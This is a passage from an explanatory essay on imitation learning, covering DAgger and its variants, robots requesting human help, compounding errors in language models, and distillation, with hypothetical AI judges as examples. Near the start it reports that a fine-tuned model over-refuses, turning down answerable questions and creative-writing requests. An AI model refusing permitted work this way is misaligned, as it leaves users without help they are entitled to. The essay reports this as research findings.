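The factuality score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this exaggerates the improvement because the score counts a refusal as completely accurate. The share of supported claims, which leaves out refusals, rose by less. Part of that rise also comes from refusals, because the model mostly refused to write about people whom the standard model had got wrong. We can estimate from these figures that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. The model became much more cautious, but there is little sign that it could recall more.

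Gao's argument would lead us to expect greater caution, and the controlled comparison is the best evidence for it. All three models had the same number of refusals in their training data, but the one trained only on known claims refused 214 times and the one trained only on unknown claims refused four times. A likely explanation is that the first model could learn to answer when it knew the facts and refuse when it didn't, while the model trained only on unknown claims couldn't learn this because its example answers were full of facts it didn't know. However, the comparison used only one base model, and the responses with no known claims were also shorter.

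The caution also led the model to refuse prompts it should have answered. In a test with made-up terms inserted into real questions, the model trained on rewritten responses refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% for the standard model. But 37% of its refusals were mistaken, compared with 32% of the standard model's. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, most of them requests for creative writing.

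Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, favour a different explanation. They trained another small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on known facts, its accuracy remained stable.

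They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. With a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the identifiers. The model knew nothing about either kind, so both should have done equal harm if the damage came from learning to answer without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts do harm mainly by interfering with what the model has stored about similar names. When they penalised the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, the original 15-point drop shrank to about 2 points.

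This is good evidence about forgetting, but it only partly tests Gao's argument. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model previously answered correctly. Gao is concerned with what a model does when it never knew the answer, and the models in this experiment had no examples of declining to answer. Both effects could occur in the same model. Unlike the doctor's clone, a language model could learn many of the missing facts from enough text, but fine-tuning datasets are usually too small for that.

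### Copying someone who has seen the answer

An experiment in mathematics tests more closely what happens when a learner copies a better-informed expert. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a reasoning model 100 problems, with and without the correct solutions. Without the solutions, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solutions, the averages were 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses.

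They then trained two copies of the model, each on 800 correct answers. The model had written the first copy's answers working alone, and the second copy's after seeing the solutions. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8% and the first copy scored 51.0%. The second copy, which had learned to write as if it had already seen the solution, scored 20.2%.

The second set of answers was also much shorter, so the loss of doubt may not explain the whole drop. But when Kim and colleagues penalised words that express doubt during reinforcement learning, performance also fell, though by less. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), four models lost accuracy after training on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. Doubt therefore seems to help, probably by prompting a model to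 check a step before relying on it.

The harm depends on the task. In chemistry, where the training and test questions were of the same six types, learning from a better-informed copy made answers shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model needs to express doubt mainly when problems are varied or unfamiliar. Careful human decisions often concern unfamiliar cases, so an AI trained on a judge's finished rulings might learn the judge's certainty without the hesitation that came before it.

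*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews ways to reduce the problem. One is to show the expert model the criteria for a good answer instead of the solution, so it can accept several lines of reasoning. Another is to follow the expert only at tokens where its predictions are close to the learner's, which resembles Weihs and colleagues' approach.

### The robot that can only succeed slowly

Gao notes that a clone can be miscalibrated even if it sees everything the human sees. If it is worse at mental arithmetic but uses a calculator only as often as the human does, it will make more mistakes. When a clone lacks an ability the human has, copying the human may favour the wrong behaviour altogether.

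Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. We would want it to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does this, so by many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

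Christiano names three such measures: the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their behaviour, and how hard it is to tell them apart. KL divergence measures how surprising the robot's behaviour would be to somebody who expected the person's. It is infinite if the robot ever does something that the person never does. For the third measure, a judge sees one trial, equally likely to come from the robot or the person, and estimates the probability that it was the robot's. The last column gives the judge's average remaining uncertainty, where 1 bit would mean that the judge could only guess.

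| Robot's behaviour | Chance of matching the person | KL divergence | Judge's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.145 bits |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise succeeds slowly | 0.25% | Infinite | 0.05 bits |
| Always succeeds slowly | 0% | Infinite | 0 bits |

A robot that always fails scores best on all three measures, and the most useful robot scores worst. The result on the third measure depends on how we score the judge. A judge who only had to say "person" or "robot" would be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always failed or failed 5% of the time, so that test would not favour constant failure.

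The logarithmic cloning loss also favours failure. The 95% of demonstrations that show a three-second success don't affect what the robot learns, because it can't make that outcome any more likely. It can lower its loss only on the other 5%, by failing more often.

The mathematics models come close to a real case of this. They could often solve hard problems, but only through long, hesitant reasoning. Training them on short, confident solutions moved them towards that style, in which they failed more often. The same could happen to an AI that copies a judge who writes a concise, sound ruling in 95% of cases and a hurried one that misses an argument in the rest. If the AI could reach a sound conclusion only by checking every point over fifty pages, its closest match to the judge would be a hurried ruling every time.

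A different measure could solve the problem by treating a slow success as nearly the same as a fast one. But then somebody has to decide that speed matters less than whether the blocks stay up. That decision is easy for blocks and harder for rulings, where delay also hurts people. Imitation was appealing partly because nobody would have to write such priorities down.

Christiano concludes that we don't even want a guarantee that the system never does anything its user wouldn't do. He suggests having it maximise something instead. It could infer the person's goal, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, and pursue that goal in its own way, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considers maximisation a sensible fallback, and the only one we really understand, but it has its own problems, so he still wants to find a way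 to repair direct imitation. In the case of the AI judge, a rater's score would also help only if the rater could recognise that a fifty-page ruling was sound even though no human judge would have written it.

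## Interactive data collection and its substitutes

In most of the failures described so far, the clone reached situations where it had no record of what the expert would do. *Interactive imitation* fills that gap by letting the learner act during training and asking the expert for the right action in the states it reaches. The best-known method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the recoverability bound uTε′.

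Unlike DAgger, which uses one policy throughout, an earlier method trained a separate policy for each decision. The first policy acted, the expert labelled the states it led to, a second policy learned from those labels, and so on. Each policy trained on the states it would actually meet, but a ten-minute drive with ten decisions per second would need 6,000 policies.

### The DAgger loop

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the recording by ordinary cloning.
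2. The learner does the task. For every state it visits, the expert gives the action they would have taken there. In the simplest version these answers have no effect on the drive, because the car follows the learner's actions.
3. The new pairs of state and answer join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for N rounds. The policy that does best in a validation test is the final one.

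In the earlier example of twenty recorded drives, so few of the 120,000 frames showed the car off its line that a policy could get them all wrong with little effect on its training error. Now suppose this clone drives for ten minutes, spending half the time off its line, and the expert labels all 6,000 frames. About 3,000 of the combined 126,000 frames then show a drifting car. A policy that got them all wrong would have an error of at least 2.4%, so it could no longer reach a low training error without learning to handle them.

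The first few policies may be so bad that they crash at once, or spend their time in states that a better policy would never visit. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing parameter, β. At each decision, the car executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise. β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round an ordinary demonstration, and falls in later rounds. Ross and colleagues report that setting β to 0 right after the first round often works best.

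### Why the loop works

The proof treats DAgger as a case of *online learning*, in which a learner makes a choice in each round and only then sees its loss. The learner's *regret* is the difference between its average loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In DAgger, the choice in round i is a policy π_i, and the loss is its mismatch with the expert on the states that π_i itself reaches. Write ℓ_i(π) for the mismatch of any policy π on those same states. With β at 0, a no-regret method guarantees that

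$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) \;+\; \gamma_N$$

where γ_N is the regret. The left side is the average error of the N policies, each on its own states. This is the quantity ε′, which cloning leaves uncontrolled. The first term on the right, ε_N, is the error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds together. At least one of the N policies must be as good as their average, so its ε′ is at most ε_N + γ_N. Substituting this into the bound uTε′ gives, after roughly uT rounds,

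$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^{*}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with the horizon.

Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret if the loss is *strongly convex*, which means it is bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters, so that a little new data can't move the lowest point far. After a hundred rounds, one more round adds only about 1% to the data, so retraining hardly changes the policy. The policy's error on the new states is therefore close to what it would have been if it had already trained on them. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result for networks, though it can still serve as a guide.

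The other assumptions are at least as important. ε_N stays large unless some policy that the learner can represent matches the expert well on the pooled states, including the unusual ones that early policies reached. The factor u also remains, so irreversible mistakes are still a problem. If β is above 0, some of the data comes from states that the expert helped to reach. The chance that the expert acts at least once in T decisions is at most Tβ, so β has to shrink towards zero for the data to reflect the learner's own driving.

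### Games and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear model learned to set it five times a second from a small image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled frames. Extra laps did not improve plain behavioural cloning, because they added almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. The theoretical guarantee would require roughly a thousand rounds for a lap of this length, so it is very pessimistic here.

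In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of any move. It always jumped over obstacles from some way off. The clone sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because no demonstration showed how to get past one from that position. DAgger's learner also got stuck this way in early rounds, but it then learned to jump from the expert's answers. After 20 rounds, it averaged a distance of about 3,000 on stages with an average length of a little over 4,200.

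In the same game, halving β each round gave a distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when β dropped straight to 0. Ross and colleagues suggest the difference arose because early policies, acting without the expert's help, got Mario stuck against the same wall and filled the data with near-identical frames. Multiplying β by 0.9 each round made learning much slower. At that rate the expert still chooses about 14% of the actions in the twentieth round, so the data still doesn't show where the learner would go alone.

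The third test used a dataset of about 6,600 handwritten words. A program read each word from left to right, using its guess for one letter as a clue to the next. It got 82% of characters right when it ignored the previous letter. When it trained with the correct previous letter, as in cloning, accuracy rose to 83.6%. DAgger trained it with its own guesses for the previous letter, including the mistakes, and accuracy reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, but only 26 of the program's 154 inputs depended on its earlier guesses. The extra labels also required no further human labelling, because the dataset already contained the right answer for every letter. A similar loop can train language models, with a stronger model instead of a person labelling the learner's own text.

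### The burden on the human

Labels are much harder to collect when the expert is a person and the learner is a car. For fifteen ten-minute drives at ten decisions a second, the expert would have to label 90,000 decisions, and somebody has to sit in the car while a half-trained policy steers it. Adding noise to the original demonstrations avoids the second problem because the expert stays in control.

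The answers may also be worse than ordinary demonstrations. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people steer by feeling how the car responds. A driver whose steering wheel has no effect gets no such feedback. If β lies between 0 and 1, control switches at random between the driver and the learner, and the car seems to respond late. Drivers may then overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft, and the learner copies the overcorrection.

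In *human-gated* DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the learner drives until the expert thinks the car is in danger. The expert then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's recovery goes into the training data. The labels therefore come from someone who is really driving, but there are none for states in which the expert saw no need to step in. The DAgger theorem assumes a label in every visited state, so it doesn't directly apply.

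Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and then gathered up to 10,000 more. In roughly a kilometre of testing per method, the plain clone left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. They warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, and they suspect that the apparent lag was spoiling the labels. But even in the last round, the car received the expert's action 44% of the time, so the comparison is with a shared-control form of DAgger, not the simplest one.

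### Calling for help only when needed

HG-DAgger needs a person to watch the robot constantly and react quickly. The alternative is for the robot to request help, often when several networks trained on different samples of the data disagree, since they tend to diverge in states the data covers poorly. Kelly and colleagues recorded the disagreement at which drivers took over and used it to set a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states where disagreement was above the threshold collided about 12 times as often as cars that started below it.

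Disagreement can miss states that are familiar but difficult, such as when a robot lowers a ring over a peg. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) therefore adds a second signal, an estimate of the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current state. The user sets a budget, for example 1% of steps, and the program adjusts its thresholds to request help in about the most unfamiliar 1% of states and the riskiest 1%.

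They compared several methods on the ring task in simulation, starting from 30 human demonstrations. In two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the human's. LazyDAgger also makes each intervention longer. The counts of interventions and human actions come from successful attempts during training.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Successes in 100 tests without help |
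|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | None | None | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.5 | 20 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73 |

The clone received extra demonstrations to make up for the help the other methods got, so the differences don't come simply from their having more data. Removing either signal lowered success to 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people less often, but it used more than twice as many human actions per attempt as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead.

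Fewer interruptions help when one person supervises several robots. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger, and participants also found more pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger (33 compared with 21). With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots full time instead of playing the game, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

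A robot can ask for help only if it can detect that it needs it. Networks that learned from the same records may share a mistake. In the earlier driving example, all of them could learn to brake only when the dashboard light was on. None would then brake for a pedestrian while the light was off, and their agreement would give no sign that the robot needed help. The method also relies on the human giving a good answer in an unfamiliar state, which is a safer assumption for steering than for moral judgement.

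### Asking how much a mistake costs

The methods so far treat every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can go wrong on a road beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert always says to go straight on, which is easy to predict. A learner that drives off the cliff at the start could therefore agree with the expert nearly all the time.

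In their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), the learner drives until a random moment and then tries some action. The expert drives the rest of the way, and the computer records the total cost from that moment on. Training uses many such records to find a policy that chooses actions with low expected cost.

Suppose a learner with limited capacity must make mistakes either on cliff-edge bends, which make up 1% of frames, or on a gentle straight, which makes up 5%. DAgger would put the mistakes on the bends, because that gives fewer disagreements with the expert. If a mistake does 100 units of damage on a bend and 1 on the straight, mistakes on the bends do an average of 1 unit per frame, while mistakes on the straight do 0.05. AggreVaTe would put the mistakes on the straight. Its guarantee has no factor u, because its training data already includes the damage each action does.

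This information is hard to collect. Each drive gives only one example, and somebody has to swerve to learn that a swerve is dangerous, unless the expert can estimate the cost without trying it. The designers also have to define that cost, which means writing down some of what imitation was supposed to let them leave unwritten. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to neural networks and found that the learner could sometimes outperform an imperfect expert. But it assumes a source of cost estimates throughout training, which is easier to get from a planning program than from a person.

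AggreVaTe can also fail because the expert can do things the learner can't. In another example from Ross and Bagnell, a short road runs along a narrow ridge and a longer road is safe. The expert can drive the ridge, but no policy available to the learner can. Taking the ridge has good recorded outcomes because the expert finished each drive, so the learner heads for the ridge and eventually falls off. Like the robot that could stack blocks only slowly, the learner needed to do something the expert had no reason to do, which in this case was to take the longer road.

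### Corrections in a working robot

Large robot models are now trained partly on human corrections. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, then from demonstrations of one particular task. After that it practised the task on a real robot. During some attempts an operator watched and took over when the robot made a mistake, as in HG-DAgger.

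The robot also used a form of reinforcement learning to learn from attempts it made without help. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Actions that did well enough compared with this prediction were labelled "positive", and the rest "negative". The operator's corrections were always labelled "positive". The model then trained on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the label "positive".

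On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Both tasks are delicate and long. The robot has 200 seconds to make a double espresso, which at 50 arm commands a second is up to 10,000 commands, although the model outputs them in chunks. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping.

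Corrections were not enough to achieve this. The model folded T-shirts and shorts worse when trained only on demonstrations and corrections than when it also learned from its unaided attempts. Amin and colleagues give several reasons why human corrections fall short of what the theory assumes: taking over disrupts the task, operators are inconsistent, and they can't easily teach subtle qualities such as speed. The cause of a failure can also come long before anyone notices a problem. Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model, *π\*0.6* (2025), describes a robot that struggles to fit the coffee holder into the espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. An operator who steps in at that point shows the robot how to rescue the attempt, but not how to pick up the holder correctly.

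### Replacing the expert with a simulator

When only old recordings of the expert exist, Spencer and colleagues keep DAgger's loop but use a simulator in place of new answers from the expert. They call this family of methods ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). One version uses the reweighting from the pedestrian and brake light example, which requires the expert to have visited every state that the learner reaches. The weights are hard to estimate accurately, so in practice the researchers make them more equal to stop a few frames from dominating the training.

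Another version, which doesn't need the expert to have visited all those states, trains the learner to reach the same kinds of next states as the expert instead of choosing the same actions. If a car is half a metre off its line, the learner doesn't need data on what the expert would have done there, because any steering that returns the car to the recorded positions will do. However, the proof requires the learner to be able to recover in one step from any state. Spencer and colleagues admit that this is often a very strong requirement. A car, for example, can't move half a metre sideways in a step of a tenth of a second. If the learner can't recover that quickly, the loss can again grow with T².

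Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also needs only recordings and a place to practise. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as one of a family of inverse reinforcement learning methods that work like a game between two players. One player looks for a reward function f that gives the expert a higher score than the learner. The other uses reinforcement learning to find a policy π that scores well on it. If V(π, f) is the total reward of π under f, the players are solving

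$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\;\big[V(\pi^{*},f)-V(\pi,f)\big]$$

In driving, the first player might begin with a reward for staying in the lane, then switch to one for keeping a safe distance once the learner stays in the lane as well as the expert. When the learner and the expert score about the same on every available reward function, they also score about the same on the true one, provided it is among them. Because the learner has been driving throughout, it has also experienced the consequences of its own mistakes.

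This approach can require a very large amount of practice. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of interactions grows exponentially with the horizon, because the learner may have to search through every sequence of actions. With three actions and 100 decisions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. They make the number of interactions manageable by starting the learner's practice from states in the expert's recordings, much as knowing a few points along the right path makes a maze easier to solve. But a learner that always starts from the expert's states gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and its worst-case loss again grows quadratically with the horizon. Their practical method therefore starts the learner sometimes from the expert's states and sometimes from the task's usual starting point.

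Practice can also teach a learner to allow for its own weaknesses. We can picture a simple example from the same paper as a road with three lanes, where the right-hand lane is a ditch. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance of swerving right at the second of 100 steps and goes straight at every later step. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the expert did, so a swerve puts it in the ditch, and it loses about ten steps per drive on average. A learner that practises whole drives learns to move left first, which the expert never does. A swerve then only brings it back to the middle, so it loses nothing.

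These methods replace the expert's answers with a simulator or with safe opportunities to practise. Cars and robot arms have reasonably good simulators. A learner would need a simulator that predicted how people respond to practise setting interest rates or deciding evictions.

### Learning when to stop

A learner may also have to work in an environment that differs from the one it trained in, without an expert or a simulator to help. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the learner stop instead of guessing. The learner has full demonstrations from the first environment, but its recordings of the expert in the new one show the states without the actions. For example, a car company might have complete driving logs from one city but only dashcam footage from another.

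Their algorithm for consistent experts, SeqRejectron, starts with all candidate policies that agree with every demonstration. It picks one of them to act and a small group of others as *validators*. The chosen policy acts until any validator would take a different action, then stops.

Using every candidate as a validator would make the learner stop far too often, so the algorithm needs a small group that still gives a warning in time. If 20 policies are drawn at random from the candidates, then by symmetry the chance that a particular one disagrees with the policy in control before the other 19 do is at most 1 in 20. This argument doesn't cover the expert's policy, which is one of the candidates but not a random draw. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some way of choosing validators gives about the same protection against any single candidate, including the expert's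 policy. The number of validators depends on the level of protection, not on the length of the task.

This could help with some of the misleading cues from earlier. Suppose the clone of the housing officer is used in a town where clinics don't write letters. The officer has also worked there, and the case files survive, but without the decisions. "Let tenants stay if they have a letter" and "let tenants stay if they are ill" both fit all the old decisions, but they give different answers for an ill tenant in the new town. With suitable validators, the clone would stop and refer that case to a person. It could not do this if the officer had learned about the illness by phone and left it out of the files.

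Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the environment where it trained, and that in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. Halving both the stopping rate and the loss takes about four times as many demonstrations if the expert is consistent, and at least eight times as many in the worst case if the expert varies. Neither guarantee limits how often the learner stops in the new environment, so it may stop at the first step every time if the two environments are very different.

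There also has to be a plan for what happens after the learner stops. Goel and colleagues prove that if the expert takes over, performance on the whole task stays close to what it would have been with the expert in charge from the start, so the learner seldom gets into a state the expert can't recover from before it hands over. A car can pull over if no expert is available, but a system treating a patient for sepsis needs a doctor on call in case it stops halfway through.

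## Imitation in language models

A language model trained by imitation learns to continue text that other people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias* because training exposes the model only to other people's text.

Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 during a long calculation. Published text rarely contains this error, and even more rarely shows it being corrected, so the model may carry the 54 into the next step.

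In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called *scheduled sampling*. At each position in a training text, the model receives either the human's previous token or its own prediction of that token, chosen at random. The share of the model's own tokens rises during training, so the model learns to continue its own output.

The weakness of this method is that the target stays the same whatever the model has written. Suppose the human text is "The meeting is on Monday", and the model predicts "Monday" as the fourth word. The target for the fifth word is still "Monday", so the model learns to write "The meeting is Monday Monday". Fixed targets did no harm in DAgger's handwriting test, because a wrong guess about one letter doesn't change what the next letter is. In prose, the right next word depends on the words before it, so somebody has to look at what the model wrote before choosing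 a target.

### The argument that errors grow exponentially

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same mismatch to argue against the whole approach of generating text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a chance ε of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. (This is stricter than the per-step error used so far, since a harmless difference from the expert doesn't count.) The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

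$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the error rate per token, ε, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Training can lower ε, but unless ε reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly fail.

LeCun assumed that errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists two more assumptions, that the error rate is the same at every position and that the model never recovers from an error.

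Independence turns out to matter less than the other two. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that token t spoils an answer that was correct up to that point. If a spoiled answer stays spoiled, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-\varepsilon_t)$$

This is true however the errors are related. The product falls exponentially if $\varepsilon_t$ stays above some fixed level, but it may fall much more slowly if $\varepsilon_t$ is smaller for later tokens. In a mathematical proof, for instance, most of the risk of error might come from choosing the method, and little from the algebra that follows.

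*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) develops this idea by separating a small number of *key tokens*, which determine where the answer goes, from the rest. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-\varepsilon_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-\varepsilon_{\text{other}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have an error rate of one in 100,000. The answer is correct 60% of the time. If doubling its length also doubles the number of key tokens, the figure drops to 36%, as LeCun's formula would predict from the average error rate. If the longer answer has only 60 key tokens, the figure is 54%. Uneven error rates therefore help only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The paper supports its model with other researchers' findings, which don't establish how fast the number of key tokens grows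 in practice.

Recovery from errors makes a larger difference, but some theories rule it out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable if the output has to match a reference text exactly, but not if a reader only wants the answer to a sum, because the model can write 54 and then correct it to 56.

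Miranda suggests modelling a text as either on track or off track at each step, with probability ε of going off track and probability r of returning. Over a long text, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + ε) instead of falling to zero. With ε at 1% and r at 10%, it settles at 91%. Miranda proposes comparing this model with LeCun's on systems that have a checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, but does not report results.

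A defender of LeCun's formula could say that a mistake the model later corrects never took it outside the set of correct answers. This saves the formula, but ε is then no longer the rate of visible mistakes. ε could be very small even in a model that often makes mistakes, and we would have to measure it by checking finished answers.

### Closing brackets and adding numbers

Foster and colleagues tested imitation on very simple text, strings of opening and closing brackets of three types. The models had to complete each string so that every bracket closed in the right order. The researchers first trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 as the expert. A second model with the same design but random starting parameters then learned from the expert's completions. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one.

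With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator fell further short of the expert as the completions got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest an explanation other than compounding error, which is that longer strings required a more complicated policy. A measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its parameters, also rose with length, and their theory predicts a larger loss when the expert is more complex, even if length itself does no extra harm. The evidence is a correlation in one small task. In that task, the imitator also could not recover from a mistake, because no later bracket can repair a wrong one.

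It is doubtful that a model that copies people could match them exactly, even in principle. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies how many times worse a trained model can be than the best model its design allows when an exact match is impossible. In the worst case, this factor must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text for any training objective in the style of next-token prediction. Other ways of learning from the same data could in principle keep it constant, but may need far more computation. So errors in text can compound in theory, though linear growth is much slower than LeCun's exponential growth.

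Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly measured how errors accumulate in large language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

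A model that consistently got 99% of turns right would have a less than 50% chance of a perfect record after 69 turns. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns had dropped, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its own previous total, whether or not that total was right.

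To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. By turn 100, models did somewhat worse than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The models did much worse when earlier answers contained errors, and worse still as the share of errors rose. Larger models had the same weakness. Earlier mistakes in these models therefore make later ones more likely, so errors build up faster than suggested by LeCun's formula, which treats mistakes as independent.

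Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict likely text. A page with several wrong sums was probably written by somebody who is bad at sums, so another wrong sum is a good prediction. On this account, the model treats its own mistakes as evidence about who is writing and accurately imitates a careless writer, unlike the car that drifts off its line and is lost in an unfamiliar state.

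Models that write out their reasoning before answering, often called *thinking models*, did not have this problem and could do far more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, could not do even four. R1, the thinking version, did over 100, and GPT-5 did more than 2,100. Developers usually train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely ones. That may explain part of the improvement, but thinking models also do more computation before they answer, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

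These results are from 2025, and by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun's formula allows for some of this progress. As Sinha and colleagues point out, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model manage tasks about ten times as long, so a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task it can finish. But LeCun expected that planning and reasoning would require systems of a very different design, and current models still produce their reasoning one token at a time. Compounding error is a weakness of models that imitate and answer directly, but it has not imposed the limit he predicted.

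### A stronger model as the expert

To apply DAgger to text, an expert would have to read what the model wrote and say, at every token, what should have come next. *On-policy distillation* gives this job to a stronger model, the *teacher*, from which a weaker model, the *student*, learns. According to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student "determines where supervision is evaluated", while the teacher supplies the target probabilities.

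The student first writes a complete or partial answer. The teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token after the same preceding text. Finally, training makes the student more likely to choose tokens that the teacher favours more than the student does, and less likely to choose the others. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_{t}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

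where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token t. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the term is about 2.3, a large penalty. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the term is about −1.1, a reward. Written in the same way, the earlier loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{expert}}}\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

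The main difference is that SFT averages its loss over text the expert writes, while on-policy distillation averages over text the student writes. SFT penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the expert writes. On-policy distillation minimises the *reverse KL divergence*, which, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but lets it leave out some things the teacher would write. If a teacher solves a problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, a student with the capacity for only one method can learn just algebra.

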